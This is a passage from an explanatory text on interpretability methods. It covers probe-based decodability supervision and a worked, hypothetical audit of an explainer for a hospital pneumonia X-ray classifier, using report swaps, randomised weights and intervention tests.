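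Language loss rose by 0.010 nats with 64 words, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and by 0.14 to 0.20 nats with 512 words. With 512 words, the heads could also do well on a badly designed loss by always predicting "absent", and only the new probes showed that the heads had made nothing readable. The benefit does not extend to words outside the chosen list, and it fades within a few hundred steps if training continues without the heads.

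Decodability supervision also shares the basic limit of probes, which is that a model may not use the information that can be read from its activations. The chosen words were readable from Pythia's activations, but patching those activations hardly changed its behaviour. A hospital could train its pneumonia classifier to keep "consolidation" readable. A probe would then correctly detect it in the activations, but the classifier could still use the tag.

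### Checking an explanation of the X-ray classifier

Suppose that classifier outputs "pneumonia" for one of the hospital's images, and an explainer that also reads the radiologist's report gives the explanation "consolidation in the left lower lobe". Šekrst and Geld argue that a check must be able to refute the explanation and must use something that the explainer's training could not have adapted to. The auditor should therefore first turn the explanation into a claim that a test could refute, for example that replacing the consolidation with healthy lung tissue would lower this image's pneumonia score by at least 0.10.

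Next, the auditor lists everything the explainer uses and marks what the classifier had, which is the image and its own activations and output. Outside information includes the report, any correct label used to pick the class, the patches pasted over the image to make a heat map, and the medical knowledge of the language model that writes the text. If the report states the diagnosis, the auditor lists it twice, as text and as a label.

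The auditor then keeps the image, activations and output fixed and changes only the report. The auditor reruns the explainer with the original report, a blank one, and reports from other patients with either the same finding or a different one. Suppose that over 100 images, the named cause changes 6 times with the original report, 9 times with a same-finding report and 74 times with a different-finding report. The named cause then depends on the report's medical content, and the auditor should reject the explanation as evidence about the classifier, although it could still be true. If blanking the report only changes "consolidation" to "a whitish area" in the same place, the report affected only the wording and the explanation passes.

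An explanation that passes could still come from the X-ray, which a vision-language model can read without the classifier. So the auditor randomises the classifier's weights and gives the explainer the resulting activations. The auditor should keep the stated output as "pneumonia", because changing it could change the explanation by itself. If the explainer names the consolidation about as often as before, its answer does not depend on what the classifier learned, and the auditor should again reject it.

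Sarpong and Commey call this kind of check necessary but not sufficient. A harder version swaps in a second trained classifier, much as *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* compared three models on identical text. A classifier trained on data with the same pneumonia rate at every hospital should rely less on the tag. If an intervention confirms this but the explainer gives the same reason for both classifiers, its explanations don't reflect the difference between them.

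These checks concern where the explanation came from. To find out whether it is true, the auditor has to intervene on the cause it names. With invented numbers, the results might be:

| Change to the X-ray | Pneumonia score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| Healthy tissue in place of the consolidation | 0.88 |
| An edit of the same size elsewhere in the lung | 0.89 |
| Plain background in place of the tag | 0.35 |
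| Both the consolidation and the tag replaced | 0.33 |

Removing the consolidation lowers the score by 0.02, far less than the 0.10 that the auditor specified and barely more than an unrelated edit does, so the explanation fails the test. The last row shows whether the classifier could use the consolidation once the tag was gone. A score of 0.05 there would have meant that it could, and that the explanation was incomplete rather than wrong.

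If removing the consolidation had instead lowered the score to 0.40, the explanation would have passed the test for this image. The auditor should then repeat the test on images the classifier gets wrong, where the features it relies on are most likely to differ from the radiologist's.
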